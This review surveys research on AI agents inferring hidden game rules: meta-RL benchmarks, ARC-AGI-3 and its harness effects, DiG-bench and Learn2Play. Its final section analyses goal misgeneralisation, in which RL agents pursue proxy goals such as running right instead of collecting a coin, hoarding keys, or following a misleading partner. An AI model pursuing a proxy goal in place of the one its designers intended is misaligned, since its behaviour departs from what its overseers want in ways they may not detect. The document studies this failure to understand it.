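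Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) point out in *XLand-MiniGrid* that other researchers could not easily check the result, because DeepMind has not released XLand and one training run of AdA took five weeks. Nikulin and colleagues therefore built an open version on a flat grid, which can simulate millions of steps per second. It comes with ready-made sets of one to three million tasks, each with up to 18 production rules.

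In one example, the agent must put a red circle next to a green one, but the grid has no red circle. To make one, it has to place a blue pyramid next to a purple square. If it places the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the trial becomes unsolvable. The tasks include such dead ends deliberately. Random play earns half the ideal observer's score in Alchemy, but here it tends to destroy something the agent needs. The agent also starts with less information than AdA, because both the goal and the rules are hidden. A step limit prevents it from trying everything again in each trial, so it has to remember what went wrong.

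Nikulin and colleagues trained agents with recurrent memories and found that they struggled even with the least varied tasks, especially new ones. *XLand-100B* (2024) explains that progress had been slow because meta-RL agents have to train on many different tasks to generalise. This takes a lot of computation, so most earlier experiments used either very simple tasks or a small range of hard ones. Researchers still use the open version. For instance, *ARM-FM* (2025) tests adaptation on 1,000 of its medium-difficulty tasks.

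### Changing only the rule

XLand varies the layout, the objects, the goal and the rules together, so it can be hard to tell which change caused a failure. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) varies only the rule. The world is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step the agent flips one cell, and then all the cells update at once. Each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, which gives 256 possible rules. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. It sees the row and the time, but not the rule, which changes from one episode to the next.

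Under rule 0, every cell becomes 0 whatever the agent does. Under rule 204, every cell keeps its value, so the agent only has to flip the 1s one by one. Under a chaotic rule such as rule 30, a single flip can spread irregular changes along the row.

Pan held back 30 rules and trained seven kinds of agent on other rules, running each kind 20 times for 200,000 steps. DQN learns the value of each possible action. RAD and CURL are methods for making DQN less sensitive to small changes in its input. PEARL adds a network that summarises recent steps to identify the rule. PPO adjusts the policy directly, and Pan also tried it with domain randomisation (DR), which varies the training conditions. The last agent learns a world model in the style of DreamerV3. The table also includes a program that applies Bayes' rule to a list of candidate rules.

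| Method | Success on training rules | Success on held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| DQN with CURL | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| DQN with RAD | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| DQN with PEARL | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| PPO with DR | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| World model | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Bayesian program | 27.3% | 20.2% |

The learned agents succeeded 30% to 42% less often on held-out rules. Pan interprets this as a failure to transfer to new rules, but the held-out rules were also harder. The selection method favoured unusual rules, and 22 of the 30 were chaotic. Pan also tested a planner that knew the true rule and tried 512 random sequences of actions before each move. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes in the main test. In a smaller test with one episode per held-out rule, it succeeded in 2 of 30, and in none of the 22 with chaotic rules. The planner had nothing to infer, so its failures there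 must come from the difficulty of controlling the row.

Inferring the rule is the easy part for a player that knows how the game works. Every update shows the rule's output for each pattern in the row. A random row of 32 cells usually contains all eight patterns, so one step is often enough to identify the rule. The Bayesian program can use this, and it did much better than the learned agents, but it still succeeded about a quarter less often on held-out rules. Pan tried it with a list of all the rules and with a list of only the training rules, but gives just one pair of scores. If those scores come from the full list, the program was given the held-out rules too, so it must have done worse on them because they are harder.

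The learned agents also had trouble when there was no rule to infer. Pan trained two versions of DQN on rule 204 alone, where flipping each 1 in turn always succeeds within the 32 steps. Both versions succeeded in fewer than 1% of episodes. Low scores in the main test therefore reflect poor control at least as much as poor inference.

Some of the other figures are unreliable. Pan reports that on the training rules, DQN's rows ended at an average distance of 0.927 from the goal, where 1 means that every cell is wrong. But 13.2% of those episodes ended with at most a tenth of the cells wrong, which would make the average 0.88 or less.

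Five of the seven agents choose each action using only the current row and the time. A single row does not reveal which rule produced it, and these agents have no memory for collecting evidence. Pan lists the lack of agents with long memories as a limitation. The kinds of agent that adapted in Alchemy and XLand have therefore not yet been tested on this task.

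## Unfamiliar game rules and agents built on language models

V-MPO could hold a guess about Alchemy's hidden chemistry only as activity inside its network, whereas an agent built on a language model can also write its guess down. While it plays, it produces text such as "the blue block may turn the key", chooses an action to test this, and compares the result with its prediction. Its weights stay fixed during play, as in meta-RL, so it must store what it learns about the game outside them, for example in the record of earlier moves, a file of notes or a program that simulates the game.

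The software around the model, known as the harness, gives it memory, tools and a way to act, and so determines how much of its earlier thinking the model receives at the next move. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the agent keeps its theory of the game as a program. In one game, the agent carries a key around a grid. The program predicts that the key will stay orange, but after the next move the key is blue. The harness cancels the remaining planned moves, and the agent revises the program to account for the change of colour.

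### Games without instructions

The training data of language models covers many games, so a test of rule discovery needs games that are new to them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes 135 such games, built by its own studio. At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. In the prompt, the agent is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to find out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

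The designers kept out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic expectations, such as that objects persist and collide. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions.

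Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

The baseline is the upper-median count among the people who completed the level, for example the third best of five. If this person needed 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the efficiency is 0.5 and the level score is 25%. Without the square it would be 50%, which the designers thought too generous to an agent that takes twice as long. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky exploit from dominating the result. (The paper's prose limits a level to 115%, but its formula squares the cap and so allows about 132%.)

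Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of actions on each, earns 25% of 6/15, or 10%, for the game. A further cap prevents unusually fast play on a few levels from making up for levels the agent never completes.

This count includes the actions an agent takes both to work out the rules and to apply them. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent failed to work out the rules or that it worked them out but applied them badly.

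### From 0.50% to 62.7%

A small network trained without a language model won the competition that preceded the full release. In the summer of 2025, the foundation published three preview games and held back three more for scoring. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to train a convolutional network to predict which actions would change the picture. It tried promising actions until some combination won the level, so its score is weak evidence that it had inferred any rules.

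When the full set came out in March 2026, the leading language models scored below 1%. The foundation tests them on 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at the human pace, would score 6.7%.

In July 2026, the foundation measured a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's "Standard" harness, in which the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. It reported 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

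Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, make the comparison more informative:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking per move raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. The simplest explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its theory of the game at every move, and extra effort helps it do this. More effort also lowered the cost of the Standard runs, from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

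### How much was memory

OpenAI had reported the same effect for an earlier model in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which surprised the company because the model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for only about forty pictures of the grid at one character per cell.

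OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material when space ran out. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The report gives no separate score for each change, and the company has an interest in a higher figure, but ARC Prize's measurements of Astra are consistent with this improvement.

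Other researchers have tested Sol on the public games with more elaborate harnesses. The table shows its scores at maximum reasoning effort.

| What the harness provides | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Record of moves and brief notes | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| Earlier reasoning kept, long history summarised | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex, with files and the ability to run code | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
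| Codex, with a required written theory of the game and prompts to rethink after failures | 96.0% | Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* |
| Schema, with a program of the game that the harness checks | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |

The weights were the same in every row, so the early scores greatly understated what the model could do. The exact differences are less reliable because the teams used different software and action limits. Sol was also released after the public games, so its training data may have included them. GPT-5.4, which does not have this problem, scored 0.20% in the official harness and 34% on the public games in the simplest of Rodionov's setups. Part of that gap is due to the public games being easier.

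The foundation tests models with so little help because, if people write strategies for the games into the harness, the score partly measures those people's intelligence. This objection is weaker for a harness that only returns the model's own earlier reasoning, since it adds no human knowledge of the games. The foundation also found that gains from harnesses with human-written strategies can be erratic. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

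Memory is also far from the whole explanation. A better harness alone was not enough for Opus 4.6 to make progress on the second of those games, which GPT-5.6 Sol has since completed. In Rodionov's experiments, changing the model often mattered more than changing what the agent had to write down.

### Prose, programs and checks

An agent that records a rule as a program, rather than in prose, can run it to predict what a series of moves would do and test it against everything that has already happened. But a program takes time to write, and a wrong one gives precise predictions that mislead the agent.

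Rodionov compared four versions of an agent that runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. All four could write and run code at any time. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify the program, for example by replacing several special cases with one general rule. The fourth had a fixed format for the program, as well as tools that replayed the whole history through it. To pass this replay, the program had to reproduce all 4,096 cells of every recorded picture, except for animations and pictures that ended a level.

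The table gives average scores in per cent over the 25 public games.

| Model and effort | Notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the program made GPT-5.5 perform worse at both effort levels. The version with checks scored highest in every row, but it used roughly two to three times as much compute as the version with notes. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, an updated version with notes alone completed all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

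Each agent played each game only once, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. In one game, the checked version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.8%, while the version with notes scored 90.6%. That difference alone shifted the 25-game average by 3.4 points, more than the gap between the two versions in the last row.

Zeng and colleagues found a larger benefit from programs. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took humans the most actions. Schema, their full harness, scored 72.9%, but the score fell to 58.8% when prose replaced the program. In one level, the agent had to move and rotate pieces so that their connectors matched without overlapping. The agent with a program listed the possible arrangements and needed 279 actions, while the agent with prose kept reconsidering how the connectors worked and needed 1,219.

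Both studies suggest that programs help mainly when something checks them against the game, although the studies also differed in their choice of model and games. Schema has tools for testing its program against the history, using it to search for a plan, and stopping automatically when a prediction fails. Without the automatic stop, Schema scored 52.4%, lower than with prose. In one level, the agent without the stop assumed that it could use a refuelling station repeatedly, carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at a station it had already emptied.

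Astra developed something similar without such a harness. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves.

An agent with a correct program can still play inefficiently. In another level of Zeng and colleagues' test, the agent's program had reproduced all 252 moves so far. The agent finished the level in 65 actions with Schema's search tools, but took 233 without them, when it worked out its route by hand.

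### Playing with and without the rules

An experimenter can separate finding a rule from using it by giving the agent the rule. Wang and colleagues did this in Alchemy, where V-MPO played almost perfectly once it received the true chemistry. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) did the same with a language model in *DiG-bench*.

DiG-bench contains 70 games made of short strings of text, usually a single line, so a player does not need to interpret a picture. The rules and winning conditions are hidden. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games have a "creative mode", a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up its limited steps and lives. Extra moves within those limits are not penalized, so an agent can run experiments that do not lead directly to the goal.

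In one game, the player has learned that activating an object marked "n" builds a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a barrier three characters wide. The player experiments in creative mode and discovers that standing on the symbol "~" triples the bridge's length. It then goes back, carries the "~" to the barrier, builds a longer bridge and crosses.

Without the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of how each game worked and what counted as winning, with no advice on strategy, it won 69. In the remaining game, it completed seven of eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using creative mode. In these games, the model's main difficulty was finding the rules, since it could nearly always use them once it had them.

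Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that played in both conditions. Stronger models find more of the rules for themselves, and Claude Opus 5 won 50 games without help. At least one person won each game at the first attempt, though Battleday and colleagues recruited partly from puzzle-solving communities, and some plays lasted more than an hour. On the levels that both people and Gemini completed, people took 49 steps on average and Gemini took 46.

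More elaborate harnesses gave no clear benefit in Battleday and colleagues' tests of the 20 hardest games. Prime Agent, a harness for Opus 5 that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did no better than the basic harness with the same model. One likely reason is that the basic harness in DiG-bench already kept the model's reasoning between moves where the provider allowed it, and most games were short enough for the model to see the whole history. The basic harness therefore had few of the memory problems that OpenAI had found in ARC-AGI-3.

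Schema improved results on the 21 public games, at least with GPT-6 Astra. Zeng and colleagues report that, at medium effort, Astra won 11 games and lost 96 lives with the basic harness, and won 19 games and lost 34 lives with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 games with the basic harness and 21 with Schema. A harness that makes an agent check its theory can therefore help it find rules, but Astra needed little of that help at maximum effort.

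Battleday and colleagues also argue that ARC-AGI-3 is partly a test of vision. They rewrote five of its public games as strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. It needed a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. However, some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text. Gemini also played the text versions in harnesses with better memory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing pictures with text.

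These successes do not necessarily mean the models could discover any kind of rule. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models by reinforcement learning on so many environments that a new short game often resembles something from training.

### The same rule in a new scene

An agent that improves over repeated attempts at the same game may have learned the rule or memorised which moves worked. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish between the two in *Learn2Play Bench* by changing the scene while keeping the rule.

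The study introduces 20 text games with unusual rules. In an office game, for instance, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can use its experience from earlier episodes. In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change every time.

In a game called Poisoner, the agent chooses dishes for a king from a changing menu and has to work out his fixed tastes from what he accepts and refuses. An agent built on GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five episodes, even though the king had accepted some dishes in that position and refused others. An agent built on Kimi K3 compared the dishes he had accepted, concluded that sourness and then temperature did not matter, and went on to test saltiness.

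For the ten changing games, Li and colleagues also created a version in which the scene stayed the same. They measured how fast each agent improved, in points per episode on a scale where 100 is a reference score for good play. The models used the OpenCode harness unless the table names another.

| Agent | Same scene every time | New scene every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
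| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Seven of the nine improved more slowly when the scene changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the scene stayed the same but was among the slowest when it changed, so much of what it learned probably applied only to that scene. In one office game, Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning, while Opus 5 used a rule it had learned from earlier bosses.

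Still, every agent improved with new scenes, by roughly 16 to 34 points from the first episode to the tenth, assuming a steady trend. A version of Opus 5 that kept no memory between episodes did not improve. The gains therefore depended on experience, and some of what the agents learned carried over to scenes they had not seen. This learning may include general familiarity with how a game works as well as knowledge of its exact rule.

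The game records also include agents that knew a rule but planned badly. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms and has to discover which combinations are forbidden. Opus 5 correctly stated that an actor must not stay next to a scholar and that guests with lanterns must not have a room with a mirror. It then gave each guest the first room that seemed safe, and had no safe room left for the last actor. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for guests with fewer options.

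Other agents wrote down rules that went beyond their evidence. In GemForge, the player combines gems to make more valuable ones. After a single failed combination, one agent wrote itself instructions that ruled out every combination of higher-grade gems, including many it had never tried. Its score then stayed at 83 out of a possible 791.

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep the full record of its games, so that it can go back to the evidence when a rule turns out to be wrong. The advantage of keeping the full record seems to depend on the model. Kimi K3 did best with it, reaching an average best score of 63.3, slightly higher than with methods that summarised experience. But Opus 5 scored 60.9 with the full record and 66.1 with a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode.

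The harness had a larger effect here, as it did in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, and Opus 5's rose from 74.5 to 81.8 in Claude Code. Li and colleagues think one reason is that developers train their models to work with their own harnesses.

They also report that the best human players outperform the agents, with an average best score of 84.3, based on the top player in each game from a group of 21 to 30 students. The average for all eligible players was 43.6, well below most of the agents. After a drop in score, the top three human players in each game beat their own record on the next attempt in a third of cases, compared with 22% for agents using Opus 5. The agents also repeated more of their previous moves. The agents seem to settle sooner on a strategy that works fairly well, although the human sample is small, with only 39 setbacks.

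### Rules that change during play

In all these tests, the rule stays the same while the agent is learning it. In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the player can change the rules, which appear as rows of word blocks such as "wall is stop". If the player pushes "stop" out of the row, walls no longer block the way. An agent has to treat the rules as editable and predict what each change will do.

Language models handled unfamiliar game rules poorly in 2024. In *Baba Is AI*, Cloos and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 on a simplified version of *Baba Is You*. The models failed badly when they had to change and combine rules. Those models are now several generations old. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten the first stages of *Baba Is You*, in a run shared by Piotr Migdał and Piotr Grabowski. The early stages are a gentle introduction, so this shows progress but doesn't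 establish how well current models handle the harder puzzles.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, the rule changes without warning. The player matches each card to one of four others and is told only whether the match is right or wrong. The rule might at first be to match by colour, then change to shape or number after a run of correct answers, usually ten.

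A player who has permanently ruled out shape and number will never adapt to a switch to either of them, but one who allows for a change can treat the first unexpected "wrong" as a sign that the rule has switched and try another feature. Suppose each card matches one card by colour, a second by shape and a third by number. The first error after a switch is unavoidable, and the next guess is right half the time, so an ideal player makes an average of 1.5 errors per switch. Psychologists count how often people keep using the old rule, as people with frontal lobe damage commonly do.

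Hao, Alexandre and Yu gave the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025. The models matched or exceeded human performance when they received the cards as text and reasoned step by step, but their results depended heavily on the prompt and on whether the cards were presented as text or pictures. Because the test is famous and has only three possible rules, a language model may have learned in training that the rule switches. An unfamiliar game whose rule changed without warning would be a harder test of whether an agent can stop using a rule that no longer works.

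## When an agent learns a shortcut instead of the rule

In the card-sorting test, a player who sorts by the wrong feature soon hears "wrong". An agent in training gets that kind of correction only if some episodes reward the rule and not the alternative. If another strategy earns the same reward in every episode, the agent can reach a perfect score without learning the rule, and its designers may not find out until it faces a situation where the rule and the strategy call for different actions. Hill's agent probably took this kind of shortcut by learning "not a candle" as a list of other objects. Other agents have learned shortcuts for collecting a coin, playing Pong and finding out what the current rule is.

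### Why reward may not settle what the agent learns

Suppose a designer wants an agent to collect a coin, and the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. Let R₁ be a reward of 10 for touching the coin and R₂ a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end. At every step of every training episode, the two are equal:

R₁(s, a, s′) = R₂(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, a the agent's action and s′ the state that follows. The learning algorithm has no other information about what the designer wants. If the designer ran the algorithm twice with the same random numbers, once with each reward, it would make the same updates and produce identical networks, so the finished network cannot depend on which reward the designer had in mind. Training longer on the same levels would not change this, and neither would specifying the reward more carefully, since R₁ is already correct.

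Other factors then determine which behaviour the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point to chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and to inductive biases, the kinds of solution that training tends to find first. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect the agent to learn a shortcut when the shortcut relies on simpler features than the rule does, or gives the agent something to aim for more often. "Move right" relies on simpler features because the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin.

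An agent can also learn a shortcut when its training contains evidence against it, as long as the shortcut loses it little reward. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an apple earns 1 point and a collision with a monster loses 1. Shields never earn points, but when a monster hits an agent that has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

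### The wrong goal or no goal

Langosco and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward from the intended one. The term does not cover more ordinary failures, such as getting stuck or moving at random.

To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes, using a method by Orseau and colleagues:

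p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

In the first explanation, an agent takes the path τ in pursuit of a reward R. η(R) is the prior probability of R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. In the second, the path comes from a device, which responds to what it observes without pursuing any goal. The path's probability is p_agent under the first explanation and p_device under the second. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if its test reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average over its test paths.

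Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 × 20 grid, where devices choose a direction according to the type of cell in front of them. They wrote programs to produce four types of path and calculated the probability that each came from an agent, giving the two explanations equal weight at the start.

| Path | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
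| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from a new starting point, until the path meets a memorised route | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The second path is goal misgeneralisation and the third is incompetence, although both paths can miss the goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and sensible starting probabilities for every possible reward are hard to choose. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the calculation to the video game agents described below.

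Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, by which they mean that a little extra tuning would let it do the task well. Suppose someone moves the coin to a ledge that the agent has never learned to reach. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level meets the first definition, but they would call this a failure of capability.

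### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on about 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right end. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

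The researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, which suggests that the coin had a small influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found no such influence, as their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

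When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, or roughly 2,000 of them, the agent missed it much less often, and adding more such levels reduced the rate further. The other levels varied in layout, so the agent learned to handle obstacles, but it could not learn from them to look for the coin because the coin's position never changed. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

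Varying the goal's position near its usual place worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner will usually end up close to cheese placed nearby, so these levels do little to discourage the shortcut.

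In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then was tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training didn't distinguish between those goals.

The keys-and-chests task shows how an agent can learn to pursue a means to its reward as if it were the goal. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed the ratio, so the agent needed only half the keys. Langosco and colleagues' agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward for no benefit. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the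 corner of the screen, which show how many keys it is carrying.

### A partner who goes the wrong way

In all these games, the rule was the same in every training episode. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned a shortcut even though the rule changed between episodes. The agent came from a separate DeepMind project on learning by imitation, and nobody had designed its training to produce the failure.

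The agent moves around a simulated 3D world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a particular order, which it doesn't know at the start of an episode. The order changes at random between episodes, and there are 120 possibilities. The agent gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and its observations include its past reward. In many training episodes, an expert bot accompanies the agent and visits the spheres in the correct order, though it may disappear partway through. The agent is also trained to predict where the bot is, which encourages it to pay attention to the bot.

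The trained agent follows the expert, remembers the order and continues after the expert has gone. It usually gets the order right the first time. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it to each wrong sphere, losing reward each time, and scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. Ideally, it would have stopped following the anti-expert after the first penalty and searched for the correct order by itself.

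Changing the order each episode stopped the agent from memorising one, but it could still learn a shortcut. It could find out the current order by watching its partner or by trying spheres and noting the rewards. Watching took less trial and error, and in training the partner was never wrong. So whenever a partner was there to follow, "follow your partner, then repeat the route" earned the same reward as "visit the spheres in the correct order" under all 120 orders.

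A perfect reasoner that used Bayes' rule and had learned only from this training would never infer from penalties that its partner was unreliable. Having never met an unreliable partner, it would give that possibility a probability of zero, which no number of penalties could raise. If instead one training episode in a hundred had an anti-expert, and an agent following a real expert strayed into a wrong sphere 1% of the time, the probability of an anti-expert would be about 50% after one penalty and 99% after two. The team that developed the agent similarly suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

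A standard test on held-out rules would not reveal this failure. If the researchers had held out 24 of the 120 orders and tested the agent on them with an expert present, following the expert would have worked just as well as before, because the expert would still have shown the agent the correct order.

Shah and colleagues found a related problem when the rule was written out. They asked Gopher, a language model from 2021, to evaluate expressions such as "x + y − 3" after asking the user for any unknown values. The instructions stated that the computer gives the answer once it knows the values of all the variables, but all ten worked examples contained exactly two unknowns. When Gopher received "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted a rule of asking at least one question before answering, which all ten examples also followed. It had not learned to always ask two questions, because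 it handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Gopher is too old to be a guide to current models, but the example shows that a model can learn a different rule from its examples even when the instructions state the intended one.

### Watching the opponent's paddle

In *Pong*, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can play it well while largely ignoring the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle to the ball's height with a slight delay, so the two heights are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the steadier cue.

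The researchers noticed this shortcut in an agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree, a series of simple comparisons that a person can read. The tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles. To check whether ordinary deep RL agents did the same, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both kinds of agent then played at about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the shortcut. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that played properly.

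The researchers solved the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects that the decision-tree agent receives. The new agent could play both versions, which also showed that the game can be played without seeing the opponent. But the researchers had to know which object to remove.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar weaknesses in agents playing other Atari games. They altered each game's memory while it was running, mostly to make the game easier or to change only its appearance. For example, they stopped the traffic in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road. Each agent had trained on the original version of a single game, typically for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second.

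The table shows some of the scores for three learning algorithms, with the original game first and the altered one second.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 / −15 | 18 / −15 | 9 / 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 / 0 | 31 / 8 | 33 / 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 / −2 | 99 / −1 | 94 / −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 / 475 | 1,406 / 1,158 | 11,514 / 8,252 |
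| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 / 19 | 13,525 / 0 | 6,244 / 0 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the deep agents, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that human participants also played. Its results in *Pong* and *Freeway* show that two agents trained on the same game with the same reward can learn different things.

Agents given a description of the objects on the screen, or a picture with everything else masked out, did better on the whole. Colour changes hardly affected them. In the altered *Pong*, two agents with masked pictures fell from 18 and 19 points to 12, a much smaller loss than PPO's. The decision-tree agents had the smallest overall drop, 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But when the researchers changed how a game worked, every type of object-based agent had large losses in most games. The original *Pong* result had already shown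 that an agent can know what the objects are without knowing which ones matter.

About 130 people took part in the comparison. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 and the altered version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze was different.

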